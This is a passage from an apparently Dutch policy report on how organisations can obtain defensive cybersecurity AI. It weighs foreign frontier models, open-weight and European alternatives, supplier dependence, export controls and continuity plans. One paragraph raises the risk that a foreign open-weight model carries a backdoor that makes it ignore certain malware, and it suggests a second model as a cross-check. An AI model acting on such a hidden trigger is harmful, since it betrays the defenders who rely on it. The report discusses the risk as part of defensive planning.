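Negotiating access to a foreign AI model can take months, as it did for the European Union. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and the Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. There is no public sign that a Dutch government body has its own access to Mythos.

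In October 2026, Dutch analysts from a network that includes AIVD, MIVD, TNO and Clingendael listed such dependence among the threats to national security in the government-wide national risk analysis. Hartholt (2026) reports in *Cyberaanvallen en afhankelijkheid Big Tech bedreigen nationale veiligheid* that the analysts warn other countries can increasingly use dependence on foreign technology companies to apply political or economic pressure. The analysts call European public alternatives a strategic necessity.

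They also rate an attack on a cloud company as likely and very damaging. Their analysis covers digital services in general, but such an attack would be a particular problem for defensive AI. If a municipality's files and its AI monitoring run on the same cloud, one attack could disable both when the security team most needs the monitoring.

### Four ways to obtain the AI

An organisation can rent a foreign frontier model, run an open-weight model on its own machines, choose a European model, or buy a security product with built-in AI. These options overlap, since a European model can also be open-weight.

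| Option | Capability | Cost | Control | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign frontier service | Highest | High price per token, no hardware to buy | Supplier can change or withdraw the model | Data go to the supplier |
| Open-weight model run locally | Good enough for many tasks, weaker on subtle flaws | Hardware and skilled staff | Organisation decides when to change it | Data can stay inside |
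| European model | Below Fable and Mythos | Depends on the model and where it runs | Depends on the contract and the host | Depends on the host |
| AI inside a security product | Depends on the model inside | Usually part of the subscription | Little, and the customer may not know the model | Security company and perhaps its AI supplier see the data |

Confidentiality and control are better reasons to run a model locally than price, which is rarely a good reason on its own. The smallest model in AISLE's test costs $0.11 per million tokens. A security team that used it to read 100 alerts a day, at 20,000 tokens each, would pay about $80 a year. Even at a hundred times that price, renting a model could be cheaper than buying a server and paying someone to maintain it.

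Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including three of the eight that Fort tested on the OpenBSD flaw. Running one locally keeps the logs away from its maker but does not rule out a backdoor that makes the model ignore certain malware. Van der Weide and colleagues note that users often cannot tell what data such a model was trained on, and that harmful influences are hard to detect afterwards. An organisation worried about Chinese spies could choose an American open-weight model, such as the OpenAI model that did best on the OpenBSD flaw. It could also use a second model from another country to check the first one's verdicts.

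European models are not yet a full replacement. Aerdts confirmed that none matched Fable or Mythos. The only European model in AISLE's test, Mistral's Codestral, found the FreeBSD flaw but misunderstood the code in the OpenBSD test. Codestral was a small programming model, so its results are weak evidence of what Mistral's best models can do. France, Germany and the Commission are working on a European frontier initiative, and the Netherlands has expressed conditional interest in it.

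Customers who choose a European model can still depend on an American company. For example, Van der Weide and colleagues point out that customers can use a Mistral model through Microsoft's Azure platform. A buyer who wants to avoid this dependence has to ask where the model runs and who operates the machines.

The accountancy office will most likely get its AI as part of a security product, which is the simplest option but the hardest to inspect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export controls may also reach models embedded in internal tools and agents. An order to a company the office has never dealt with could therefore disable part of its monitoring. The office should ask its security company which model the product uses, whether a substitute is ready, and what still works without either model.

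The Dutch Cybersecurity Act requires the organisations it covers to take account of weaknesses at their direct suppliers and to have a continuity plan. Aerdts wrote that the plan must cover the loss of a frontier model if the organisation uses one, but that the government will not write exit plans for organisations.

### A higher price for defensive AI

Dependence on foreign suppliers makes defensive AI more expensive, but does little to weaken the forecast that defenders will use it. A 19-day suspension covers about 5 per cent of a year, so an organisation that lost its only AI tool for that long each year would still get about 95 per cent of the benefit if attacks were equally likely every day. The loss would be larger if attackers waited for the interruption, or if the organisation had dismissed its night analysts because the AI did their work. To limit the loss, the organisation has to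 pay for a second model and keep its older alarms working all year.

Aerdts even gave a reason to expect more use of AI in defence, arguing that organisations that cannot automate their defence, and still patch or respond by hand, will become relatively more vulnerable as others speed up. AIVD and RDI had a similar pressure in mind, although ordinary software can also automate much of that work.

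The reservation about foreign suppliers counts more against the idea that every defender needs the best model. A ministry with secret files may be unable to send its logs to a foreign service. It could run a weaker model locally, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the model handles the ministry's own alerts. The ministry can test this by simulating an intrusion on two nights, one with the model running and one without it, and comparing how quickly its analysts notice.
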